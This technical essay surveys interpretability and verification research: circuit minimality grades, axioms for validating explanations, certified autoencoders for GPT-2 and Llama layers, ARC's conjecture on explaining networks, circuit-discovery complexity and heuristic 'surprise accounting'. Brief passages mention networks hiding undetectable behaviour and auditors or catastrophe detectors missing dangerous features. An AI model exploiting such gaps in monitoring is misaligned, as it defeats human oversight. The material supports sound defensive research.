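They also tested whether the match holds when the components outside the circuit take any values they could have for pictures in a region. Circuits found by setting those components to zero passed in 38 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the network, and circuits found by setting them to average values passed in 33 to 63 percent. Searching with the verifier again gave circuits that always pass, but the ones for the photographs kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they explain very little.

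For this reason, researchers also want circuits to be small, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. They illustrate them with a toy network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are bits. It has six parts:

- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise.
- v₆ always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. Equal parts cancel, so the output is always x₂.

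| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one part is essential | v₁ to v₅, which fail without v₁ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks the match | v₁, v₂ and v₃, although v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks the match | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit matches | v₁ |

Stricter grades of minimality can take many more queries. For a network with 31 components, a search that repeatedly halves the range of candidates can find a quasi-minimal circuit with about five queries, while ensuring that a circuit is locally minimal can take nearly 500. Even a locally minimal circuit may be larger than necessary, because adding a component to a matching circuit can stop it from matching. In the toy network, v₁ alone matches, v₁ and v₂ together don't, and v₁, v₂ and v₃ together do. A search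 that removes one component at a time can't get from all three to v₁ alone.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test avoids this problem. The circuit must match the network as both the input and the values outside the circuit vary, and the test has to allow every mixture of those outside values. If a circuit passes, every circuit that contains it passes too, so removing parts one by one always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. They can also calculate a lower limit on the size of any matching circuit. If removing a group of components breaks the match, every matching circuit must contain at least one of them. A solver can therefore find the smallest set with a member from each such group, and no matching circuit can be smaller than that set. In some tests on handwritten digits, removing parts one by one had already reached this limit.

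The toy network also has two circuits that match it exactly and have no unnecessary parts but explain it differently, a problem that none of the four grades solves. The circuit v₁ copies x₂, while the circuit of v₂ and v₄ computes x₂ from x₁ and whether the inputs differ. Either is enough for carrying over a proof about outputs, but matching outputs is not enough to show how the network works.

### Matching every step

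In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) give conditions for an explanation to count as valid. They adapt an idea from program analysis, where people study a simplified version of a program whose steps correspond to the original's steps. The explanation is a program with as many steps as the network. For each step, researchers supply one translation from the network's activations into the explanation's symbols and another back. The explanation then has to pass four tests, which Palumbo and colleagues call axioms.

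| Axiom | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | the symbols after running both from the start up to a given step |
| Component equivalence | the symbols after a single step that starts from the network's own activations |
| Prefix replaceability | the network's final output when the explanation does all the steps up to a given one |
| Component replaceability | the network's final output when the explanation does one step |

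Each axiom allows disagreement on a small share ε of inputs. Testing the steps one at a time isn't enough, because errors can add up. If each of twelve steps is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, the final symbols could be wrong on as many as 12 percent. With a hundred such steps, the one-step tests would guarantee nothing about the whole. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the best-known earlier study of a network that does modular (clock) addition had reported evidence only for single steps.

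Palumbo and colleagues' main example is a two-block transformer for 2-SAT, which is 3-SAT with two variables in each clause. Given ten clauses and up to five variables, the transformer predicts whether a solution exists, and it is right for 99.76 percent of test formulas. They found that the first block collects the two halves of each clause. The second block then checks possible assignments of true or false to the variables, of which there are only 32. It uses 34 neurons, each responding to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network predicts that the formula has a solution.

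The second step has two versions. In the simple version, a neuron becomes active if any choice on its list satisfies the formula. The other version uses decision trees, which can also represent choices that make a neuron less active. The decision trees were better at predicting which neurons are active, with an error on at most 18.2 percent of formulas, compared with 30.9 percent for the simple version. But the simple version was better at predicting the network's final answer, with disagreement on at most 0.29 percent of formulas, compared with 1.28 percent for the decision trees, so comparing only outputs would favor the version that describes the neurons less accurately.

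The explanation represents neurons only as on or off, but the network's answer also depends on how active they are. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced parts of the network and translated the symbols back into activations, they had to set active neurons to 2, well above their 0.5 threshold for calling a neuron active. Without this adjustment, the network's answer changed for 13.5 percent of formulas with the simple version and 24.9 percent with the decision trees.

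Passing the axioms can depend on the definition of agreement. Palumbo and colleagues found no disagreement on the clock-addition network when they treated internal values with the same effect on later steps as equal. When they instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, the values after the second step never agreed.

Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from a test set, so none of this is a proof. For the first block of the 2-SAT transformer, they found no disagreement in the clauses it collects, which let them conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate of disagreement is below 0.004 percent. That bound does not cover formulas chosen to make the explanation and the network disagree. A measured rate of agreement also adds little to the inference from g to f. If an explanation were right about every formula and the network agreed with it on 99.7 percent of them, the network would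 be right at least 99.7 percent of the time. Testing the network directly established nearly the same thing. The axioms are useful for checking whether an explanation describes the network's actual steps, but they do not prove that the two match on every input.

### Replacement networks for language models

Ladner and Althoff attempt such proofs for single layers of language models, using two types of replacement network. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations and rebuilds them from a small number of active features. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and reproduces the MLP's output, also through a small number of active features. They call a replacement δ-equivalent to the original over a set of possible activations if, for every activation in the set, each output value is within δ of the value it is meant to reproduce.

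Ladner and Althoff build the set of activations from paraphrases. They replace words in a sentence with synonyms or have a language model rewrite it, record the model's activations at one chosen word, and take the smallest box containing them. Like Hadad and colleagues, they analyze the original and the replacement together and bound the difference between them. The verifier represents each as a linear function of the input plus an error, so the variation they share cancels before it computes the bound. A typical check of one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop, although the autoencoders have between 16,000 and 131,000 features.

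Ladner and Althoff certified a gap of less than 1 for the autoencoder in GPT-2's first layer, which is about as much as paraphrasing a sentence changes the model's own activations. For Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.2 billion parameters, the limits for the autoencoder at the same layer depend on how far the paraphrases depart from the original sentences. The table gives medians and the largest gaps they found by searching for bad cases.

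| Change to the sentence | Largest gap found | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|
| one word replaced with a synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| every content word before the chosen word replaced | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| whole sentence rewritten by a language model | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The true worst case lies between the two numbers in each row. The gap grows in later layers, to the point where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features still support meaningful interpretations. The gaps found by searching grow too, so the growth is not only due to the verifier becoming less precise.

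They then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer, penalising the worst error that the verifier's limits allow. This is certified training, applied to g instead of f. It reduced the typical certified gap by about 90 percent. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which should make the result easier to read. But the typical gap was still about 50, in a test where the paraphrases typically move a value by at most 0.7. For at least one test sentence, the limit stayed at 51,200, which rules out almost nothing. In a separate test with changes of only 0.01, retraining raised the gap from 11 to 30. The retrained autoencoder also reconstructs unchanged sentences slightly less well.

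Even a close match may not preserve the interpretation. Researchers usually base the interpretation on the strongest features, so Ladner and Althoff also tested whether the top 20 stay in the top 20 throughout the box. A feature is guaranteed to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. Only two or three of the 20 met this condition, even after retraining. They think the instability probably comes from the model itself, since GPT-2 changes its next-word prediction for 21 percent of paraphrases that replace a single word. If so, a faithful replacement should be unstable too.

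Another possible reason is that the box is too large. It contains many combinations of values that no paraphrase produces, so a certificate for the whole box is stronger than necessary. In Ladner and Althoff's most striking example, a sentence asks how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features in a Gemma model concern biology, and all four drop out of the top eight at a point inside the box. An auditor who relied on those features would miss the danger. But Ladner and Althoff found that point by searching the box directly, and it may not correspond to any sentence. A failure inside the box is therefore only weak evidence that some real sentence would mislead an auditor.

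These certificates also can't yet support a claim about the model's final output. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's box from recorded activations, and they haven't proved that the previous layer's output always falls inside it. Their plan for connecting the layers resembles Hoare's rules for programs. If {A} S {B} and {B} T {C} hold, then {A} S; T {C} holds, where S and T are blocks of the model and A, B and C are boxes. This requires everything a block can output to fall inside the next block's box, but at GPT-2's sixth layer, the box they used is about five times too small. A larger box would make the limits looser, so they suggest using more computation or retraining parts of the language model to be more stable.

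Even if the chain were complete, a replacement network could be faithful within any limit on δ and still have no feature for something dangerous that the model represents. Ladner and Althoff point out that an auditor would then have nothing to notice. A gap that stays large after retraining may indicate missing features, but a small gap doesn't guarantee that they are all there.

### The cost of the match

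A query that compares f with g includes all of f, so it is usually no easier than a query about f alone. Hadad and colleagues could have asked the verifier directly whether the full network labels the three pictures correctly throughout the region. For a single property like this, going through a circuit is extra work. It could save work if people want to prove many properties, because after one proof that f and g match, any property that g satisfies by a large enough margin also holds for f. It could also save work if the proof of the match can be split into a few small checks, as might be possible for the adder.

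Extracted programs most directly test the claim comparing the effort of verifying an understood network with that of verifying software, and so far the results count against it. The adder and the written loop are both easy to verify, but no one has proved that the adder matches its network, and proving that the loop partially matches its network took far more work than verifying the loop itself. In language models, people can check individual layers quickly, but the resulting bounds are too loose to combine across layers.

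These results come from networks that weren't trained to match a readable object. Retraining the autoencoder made its certified gap much smaller, and developers could also train the network f to stay close to the readable object g. But training image classifiers to be easy to verify has greatly reduced their accuracy, and nobody knows how much performance a language model would lose.

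## How hard is it to find an explanation of a learned network?

A programmer who writes the loop that finds the largest number already has a reason to expect it to work, and the invariant makes that reason precise. With a trained network, someone has to find the reason, which can take a lot of work even when the network is tiny. Two groups published explanations of the permutation networks before Wu and colleagues found one that gave good proofs, and even that explanation fitted only about half of the networks.

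If the work of finding an explanation grows much faster with network size than the work of training does, reducing verification to understanding won't help with large networks, even if the proof is easy once people have the explanation.

### Understanding a machine part by part

In 2020, Filan developed his proposal that developers should read a network as pseudocode and check it for dangers before deploying it. He hoped that training could favour modular networks, whose parts have few connections between them and are therefore easier to study separately. He also noted that the plan could fail if no method could extract the necessary information from a typical network in a reasonable time.

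One critic liked the research but doubted that developers could use it in this way, and compared networks with laptops. Engineers design laptops to be understood, teachers have good materials for explaining them, and humanity as a whole knows how they work. Neural networks have none of these advantages. Yet even after years of training in computer science, the critic did not understand a laptop at the level of mechanisms, and wrote that it would be shocking if anyone could follow the loading of a web page down to individual logic gates.

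Filan replied that no single person has to understand everything. A laptop is transparent enough to the companies that make it, because different people understand different parts and how those parts combine. They can also leave out some detail. An engineer who treats gate faults as rare random errors will still predict the laptop's behaviour almost correctly. Another participant added that people built up to laptops gradually, over years of research, and could presumably build up an understanding of networks in the same way.

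The critic answered that this describes a different plan. Developers could train small networks, understand them, and assemble larger ones from them, much as laptop makers do, but the result would probably perform much worse than a network trained all at once. Developers who train the whole network first and then take it apart are more like nineteenth-century scientists handed a laptop. The critic suggested a compromise: train a medium-sized network, identify its parts, and use them to train a more capable one.

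Filan's reply is right about laptops, but it depends on each part doing only its own job. Engineers specify how the parts of a laptop may affect each other, but training imposes no such limits on a network. Even in a carefully designed system, separating the parts takes work. The seL4 team, for example, had to check every invariant against every operation.

The critic also pointed out that people who write a whole program themselves understand each piece and still produce bugs, because their idea of a piece is simpler than the piece itself. Filan suggested retraining each module of a network until it fits the developers' description of it. He hoped that any remaining errors in different modules would be unrelated, so that they would make the system worse at its job but not dangerous. Ladner and Althoff have since tried the reverse, retraining the description to fit the network, but the remaining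 gap between the two was too large for the result to be useful.

### How the work grows with size

The two also disagreed about cost. The critic estimated that training a network to classify ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years working out how one such network operates. At $250,000 per person-year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. The critic thought that counting researchers' time and the tuning of the training process towards the cost of training would each reduce this ratio by at most a factor of 2, and that counting data collection might reduce it by a factor of 10, which would still leave a ratio of about 1,250.

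Filan expected later attempts to take less work, since researchers had learned what to look for. He also estimated, from published measurements of language models, that the computation needed for training rises with roughly the 1.6th power of the number of parameters. A network with ten times as many parameters would then need about 40 times as much computation to train. If it splits cleanly into parts, it should take only ten times as much work to understand, so understanding would become a smaller share of the total effort. Later measurements put the power closer to 2, which supports his argument.

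On these assumptions, a ratio of 1,250 would fall to 1 for a network about 145,000 times as large. That is roughly the difference in size between an image classifier with seven million parameters and a language model with a trillion.

The critic doubted the assumption that the work of understanding a network grows only in proportion to its size. Even if a network is modular, its parts may be hard to identify, and a system that outperforms people may use concepts that people don't have. Filan agreed that unfamiliar concepts would make the work harder. If researchers had to study every pair of parts, a network with ten times as many parts would take about 100 times as much work to understand, but only 40 times as much training. Wei Dai had raised the same worry about interactions between parts in 2018.

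Crosscoder experiments on small language models give some evidence for this. With ordinary crosscoders, studying one feature at a time would miss most of what enters a typical neuron. A penalty during training reduced this mixing of features, so how much features interact depends partly on how people train the replacement network.

The dollar figures are out of date because language models can now do some of the reading that took those ten person-years. This lowers the cost for every network, but it doesn't change how fast the work grows with the network's size.

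### Searching alongside training

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), the center's founder, Paul Christiano, conjectured that a computer could search for an explanation of a network while training it, using an amount of computation comparable to that of the training. He considered such an explanation a much easier target than the one most interpretability researchers aim for, because no person would have to be able to read it.

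An explanation has to distinguish between different causes of the same behaviour. In Christiano's example, a network that predicts what a camera will show often predicts a smiling face. It might do this because it represents a person standing in front of the camera, or because it represents someone tampering with the camera to make it show a picture of a face. An explanation that fitted both cases would be useless to anyone who wants to know whether the person is safe.

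A computer can search for an explanation only if it has a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check candidates. ARC had neither in 2022. With both, the search would be like training, in that the computer could score each candidate and try to improve the score. Christiano's simplest hope was that an explanation never needs more parameters than the network. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so even then, an explanation of why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its output might need up to 175 billion numbers, far too many for a person to read.

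Many of those numbers would probably record plain facts. If a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", it does so because a person has that name and the training text mentions him, so an explanation of the network can only list the association.

The larger an explanation is, the longer it can take to find by search. Suppose someone found a network of n bits by trying every string of n bits, which takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Trying every explanation of at most n bits takes up to about twice as many attempts. But if the explanation had 2n bits, the search could take 2²ⁿ attempts, the square of the original number.

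Nobody trains networks this way, so Christiano also considered local search, which makes small random changes to a network and keeps the ones that help. Here the condition has to hold at every step. If the computer has a good explanation of the network before a change, the correction that explanation needs afterwards must be no larger than the change. He thought that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent, which people actually use but which is harder to analyse.

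He then gave a case where the simple hope fails. The Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules fit into perhaps 200 bits. But some regularity on the grid may arise from the behaviour of a particular pattern of 250 cells. The explanation is then larger than the rules, and there is no limit to how much larger it can be.

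Christiano avoids this problem by counting the computation needed to run the system as well as the computation needed to find it. His example is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Gliders can explain why activity in one part of the grid tends to follow activity in another, but only if the grid is large enough for gliders to appear often by chance.

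A rough calculation shows how this helps. A glider with a border of dead cells fills a 5-by-5 square. If each cell starts alive with probability one half, a glider facing a given way appears at any given place with probability 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. A grid of a billion cells therefore starts with about 30, and a program that examined a billion random 5-by-5 squares would find about as many. A pattern of 250 specific cells has probability 1 in 2²⁵⁰, so the grid would almost certainly not start with one. Such a pattern could explain something on the grid only if smaller patterns assembled it later, and a program that simulated enough random cells would then find it too.

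The full conjecture is that finding an explanation is no harder than finding the network and running it. Christiano wrote that he had "no strong argument" for this in the worst case, and no compelling counterexample either.

The glider argument applies only partly to trained networks. Gliders appear by chance, whereas the mechanisms in a language model come from a long training process that random sampling would not reproduce. For those mechanisms, the conjecture depends on the step-by-step condition, which could fail if several pieces of a mechanism built up in the weights without affecting the output and one small change then connected them. The explanation would suddenly have to include all the pieces. A defender of the conjecture could reply that large mechanisms would rarely arise this way, because nothing in training favors pieces that don't yet affect the output. Neither argument is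 conclusive.

Christiano planned to start with a related question: whether a computer can efficiently learn to tell apart two causes of the same behaviour. If it can't, even a perfect set of labelled examples would not be enough to train a detector for tampered cameras. One of his test cases uses the fact that if n is prime, then for any whole number a from 1 to n − 1, dividing aⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. A computer can check this quickly, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a that shares no factor with it. So a number can pass because it is prime or for some other reason. Mathematicians have found better tests that catch numbers like 561. Christiano wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could turn a test with such exceptions into a reliable one.

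### The conjecture in 2026

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) calls the conjecture a bet that explaining an interesting computational phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His main evidence is the history of mathematics. People have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them the same way. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviours, so perhaps it can also find the explanations. He gives this a chance of less than 50 percent.

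The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still describes its aim in similar terms. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the aim is a technology that would let people describe the algorithms inside a model as it is trained. But in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano concedes that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He adds that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training does. That makes the conjecture easier to refute in practice, because researchers can measure how a method scales on small networks long before they reach large ones.

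The history of mathematics is encouraging, but it may be a biased sample because mathematicians tend to work on patterns they have some hope of explaining. Written software is a less encouraging comparison. Establishing the invariants for the first seL4 proof took about three times as much work as designing and writing the kernel, even though the people who did it had access to the designers' reasons. If explaining a network also took three times as much work as producing it, Christiano could still call that "not much harder", but it would be a large expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

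Christiano's explanations don't have to be proofs, so the Collatz loop, which is short but has no known proof that it always stops, is not a counterexample to the conjecture. This also limits how much the conjecture would help with verification. If ARC found an explanation of a network that plays chess, Christiano expects that a computer could use it to predict how often the network wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. A person could not learn the rules of chess from it. No one would understand the explanation in the ordinary sense, and it might not support a proof.

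### Searching for small circuits

An explanation has to be short for people to understand it, which makes it harder to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to find small circuits in multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transformers also contain. They counted any subset of a network's neurons as a possible circuit.

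Adolfi and colleagues studied a basic query in which a researcher has a network, one input and a number u, and wants a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on that input. The researcher can easily check a proposed circuit by running it on the input. Finding one can be much harder, because a network with just 100 neurons has about 17 trillion subsets of ten neurons. They proved that this query is NP-complete, as is verifying ReLU networks.

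The query becomes even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Then even checking a proposed circuit can be difficult, because the researcher has to show that the two never differ. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Researchers can efficiently translate the one-input version into a logic problem for existing solvers, which often do well in practice, but they have no such translation for the version that covers every input.

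The table compares several queries. "Fast" means the time to answer a query grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

| What the researcher wants to find | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| At most u neurons that reproduce the output by themselves | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A circuit that reproduces the output, and one neuron it can't do without | fast | unknown |
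| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most u neurons that include a member of every matching circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | fast | unknown |

Adolfi and colleagues show that the basic query stays hard even for networks with few layers and small weights, and even if the circuit itself is small. Unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong, no fast method can guarantee even an approximate answer, in the sense of a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one.

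The second query in the table is fast because it requires only a quasi-minimal circuit, the weakest of Hadad and colleagues' four grades, in which most of the neurons may be unnecessary. To find one, the researcher can put the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one by one. The full network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a neuron must change the output from right to wrong. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, because it gives the right output but wouldn't without that neuron.

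The researcher can find a break in a network of a million neurons with about 20 tests. If the circuit still matches after half of the removals, there must be a break in the second half, and otherwise there must be one in the first half. The researcher then repeats the test on the half known to contain a break. This works even if the match comes and goes several times along the way, because the remaining stretch always starts with a circuit that matches and ends with one that doesn't.

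The last query in the table is even simpler. A researcher can find neurons that respond to cats by running the network on pictures with and without cats and looking for neurons that are active only on the pictures with cats. This test does not show how those neurons affect the output.

These results help explain why circuits have often disappointed researchers. A popular method by Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time, whenever the removal changes the output only a little. Because the method is fast, it probably can't find minimal circuits in general. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is suited to finding quasi-minimal ones, which would explain why its circuits contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs. Hadad and colleagues' experiments fit this view, since most of the circuits they found from samples failed on some nearby inputs.

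### Worst cases and trained networks

As with verifying ReLU networks, worst-case hardness does not establish how hard the problem is for the networks that training produces. For example, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether any weights fit a set of examples is NP-complete, even for a network with three neurons. People can still train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters because gradient descent finds good weights in the cases they care about.

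Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some internal structure, such as high redundancy, that makes small circuits easy to find. They think the evidence so far is against this, because current methods often disagree with each other and return circuits that don't match the network. But this evidence comes mostly from fast methods that were unlikely to solve the hard queries. Better solvers might do well on the same networks, as several solvers did on the NP-complete logic problems in the 2026 verification competition.

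The results don't refute Christiano's conjecture either. The basic query is hard because it limits the size of the circuit. Without that limit, a researcher could return the whole network, which always matches itself. Christiano allows explanations as large as the network, so his search doesn't have to find the smallest circuit. The hardness results are a bigger problem for Filan's plan, which needs descriptions short enough for people to read. Even after finding a small circuit, someone would still have to work out what it does.

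Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, a network can have hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection can find. These results apply most directly to deliberately built networks, because the constructions rely on a builder who chooses a secret and arranges the weights to conceal it, and ordinary training involves no such person. The results rule out an efficient method that finds every hidden behaviour in any file of weights, including one from a stranger. Developers who train a network themselves can follow every change to its weights from the beginning, so a search during training has information that a search of the finished weights lacks.

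## Can an argument weaker than proof do the work?

Most of the guarantees for the list transformers were weak because a proof has to allow for the worst possible behavior from the unexplained parts of a network. ARC expects this problem to be so severe in large networks that proof is the wrong goal for them. It wants to use arguments in which the unexplained parts are presumed to do nothing in particular until someone finds otherwise. These arguments give estimates, which can be wrong.

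### Why it is hard to prove that there is no pattern

Computers have calculated trillions of digits of π, and each digit from 0 to 9 makes up about a tenth of them. Nobody has proved that this continues. The digits probably occur equally often because no pattern makes one more common than another, but mathematicians have few ways to prove that such a pattern doesn't exist.

ARC gives the Collatz conjecture as another example. If n is odd, the loop replaces it with 3n + 1, which is even, so the next pass halves it. Together, these two passes multiply n by about 3/2. If n is even, one pass halves it. If the two cases came up equally often, one of each would multiply n by about 3/4, and n would tend to shrink until it reached 1. This is a good reason to expect the loop to stop, but it isn't a proof, because from some enormous starting number the odd case might keep coming up more often than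 chance would suggest.

ARC argues that large networks pose the same problem. In one image classifier, a neuron that responds to curves feeds a similar neuron in a later layer through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. Judging by these weights, the early neuron seems to help activate the later one. To prove that it does, researchers would have to examine every other input to the later neuron, since one of them might respond to the same curves and cancel the effect. In practice, they assume there is no such cancellation unless someone has found one.

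A heuristic explanation turns this habit into a method. It is a formal argument that treats the parts of a computation as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and gives a best guess on that basis. Christiano and two colleagues named this default the presumption of independence in 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a small example with three random bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the formula "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)". Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so if the brackets are unrelated, the formula is true 1/16 of the time. Once someone points out that x₂ is in both brackets, the answer becomes 1/8, because the formula is true whenever all three bits are true.

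New facts can overturn a heuristic explanation even if nobody made a mistake in it, which can't happen to a valid proof. ARC hopes to reach dependable conclusions by searching thoroughly for relations, without having to rule out every possible one.

### Surprise accounting

Gross and colleagues judged their proofs by two separate measures, length and tightness. For heuristic explanations, ARC combines the two into one number, measured in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. The formula is

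total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is, given the explanation. A good explanation has a low total.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The top half combines the eight inputs into one value through seven AND or OR gates, arranged like a knockout tournament. The bottom half combines the same inputs in the same way through another seven gates, and a final gate combines the two results. NOT gates, which swap true and false, sit at various places in between. The circuit outputs true for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, although it looks random.

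| What the explanation includes | Estimated chance of TRUE | Surprise of explanation | Surprise given explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 0.75 | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the pattern of NOT gates | 0.78125 | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, the pattern of AND and OR gates | 1 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, and 256 tosses all came up TRUE.

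The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so stating that it is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. The remaining surprise is therefore 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

The next row compares the NOT gates in the two halves at 15 pairs of matching places, which takes 15 bits to record. At each of the eight places where the inputs enter, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT gate, so matching values start out as exact opposites, a correlation of −1. At each of the seven later places, either both halves have a NOT gate or neither does. With the AND and OR gates still unspecified, the best guess is that the correlation halves at each of the three layers, which leaves −1/8 at the final gate. The chance that at least one of the two results is true rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 1/8 = 0.78125.

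Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Checking this for seven pairs takes 7 bits. Since "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One of the two results is therefore true, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise is left.

In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, we could probably do no better than to treat the output as random.

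The method also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC chose the top half of the circuit at random and made the bottom half its exact opposite, which fixed 23 yes-or-no choices. The explanation's total is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one. For a trained network, the corresponding quantity is how much selection training applied to the weights. By this standard, a plain list of facts is a good enough explanation of what a network has memorised if no other explanation has a lower total.

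ARC hoped to find explanations of real networks by gradient descent, adjusting an explanation a little at a time to lower its total surprise. But a search that keeps only clear improvements could stop too early. In the third row of the table, the pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the last step, which saves 84 bits, depends on it.

ARC has also applied the idea to the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them. ARC reports that his estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. The cubic bound was already within five percentage points of the true accuracy, so it left little room for improvement. The improvement over the much looser bounds, from proofs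 that take less computation, is more impressive. But an estimate can come close by luck, or because whoever wrote it knew roughly what the answer should be.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted a stricter test for mechanistic estimates, its term for estimates deduced from a network's structure. To pass, a mechanistic estimate must be as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

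*Competing with sampling* explains why this would be useful. Suppose developers have a detector that outputs 1 if a model's answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and they want to know how often it would output 1. They could run the model on random inputs, but they would learn very little if catastrophes are extremely rare. Now suppose they understand the detector well enough to see that it outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the conditions are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

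10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring this directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

The estimate depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If some unnoticed cause made all three hold together for one input in a billion, the real risk would be a billion times higher than estimated. Three million samples would almost certainly not include such an input.

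The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that estimates of this kind are always possible. For every type of network, there should be an estimator, a program that receives the network's weights, an explanation and a tolerance ε. The explanation can be about as large as the network. The estimator has to meet three requirements:

1. It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
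2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. This is the error that sampling 1/ε² random inputs would give on average.
3. It is mechanistic.

For example, if ε = 0.01, the estimator has about as much time as it takes to run the network 10,000 times and must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 samples.

In this form, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore lets the network take a second input, the context, which stands for the question people want to ask. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone picks a context at random, and the estimator has to be accurate on average over contexts. If there are enough possible contexts, the explanation is too short to list all the answers.

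ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, the estimator has to deduce its answer from the reason for the network's behaviour. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0 and contains nothing else useful. The estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no structural reason for the untried inputs to produce the same result. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator can't give the right answer without it.

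ARC suggests, as a rough guide, that an estimator is mechanistic if it avoids random sampling, but concedes that this isn't entirely correct. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The principle can't fully serve as one while its third requirement is undefined.

The argument for the principle is that any departure from the expected result has a cause. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and, by a simple heuristic argument, should output 1 half the time. It actually outputs 1 49 percent of the time, a difference someone could detect with about 10,000 samples. The cause may be that different gates share inputs, which an explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. There is no deeper reason for that number, but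 an estimator given the fact that only ten bits matter can find it by trying all 1,024 combinations.

With time for just 512 of them, it would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC aims to match sampling in general. ARC expects much better results on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

### Results on random networks

The clearest success so far is on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts such a network's average output from its weights, without running the network.

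The network with two identical neurons, which computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), shows how this kind of method works. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, each neuron's average is 1/4, so the average output is exactly 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. Calculating the output's variance requires more information. Each neuron has a variance of 5/48, so their difference would have a variance of 5/24 if they were independent. The actual variance is 0 because the neurons always have the same value. A method can get this right by also tracking the covariance, which measures how two neurons vary together.

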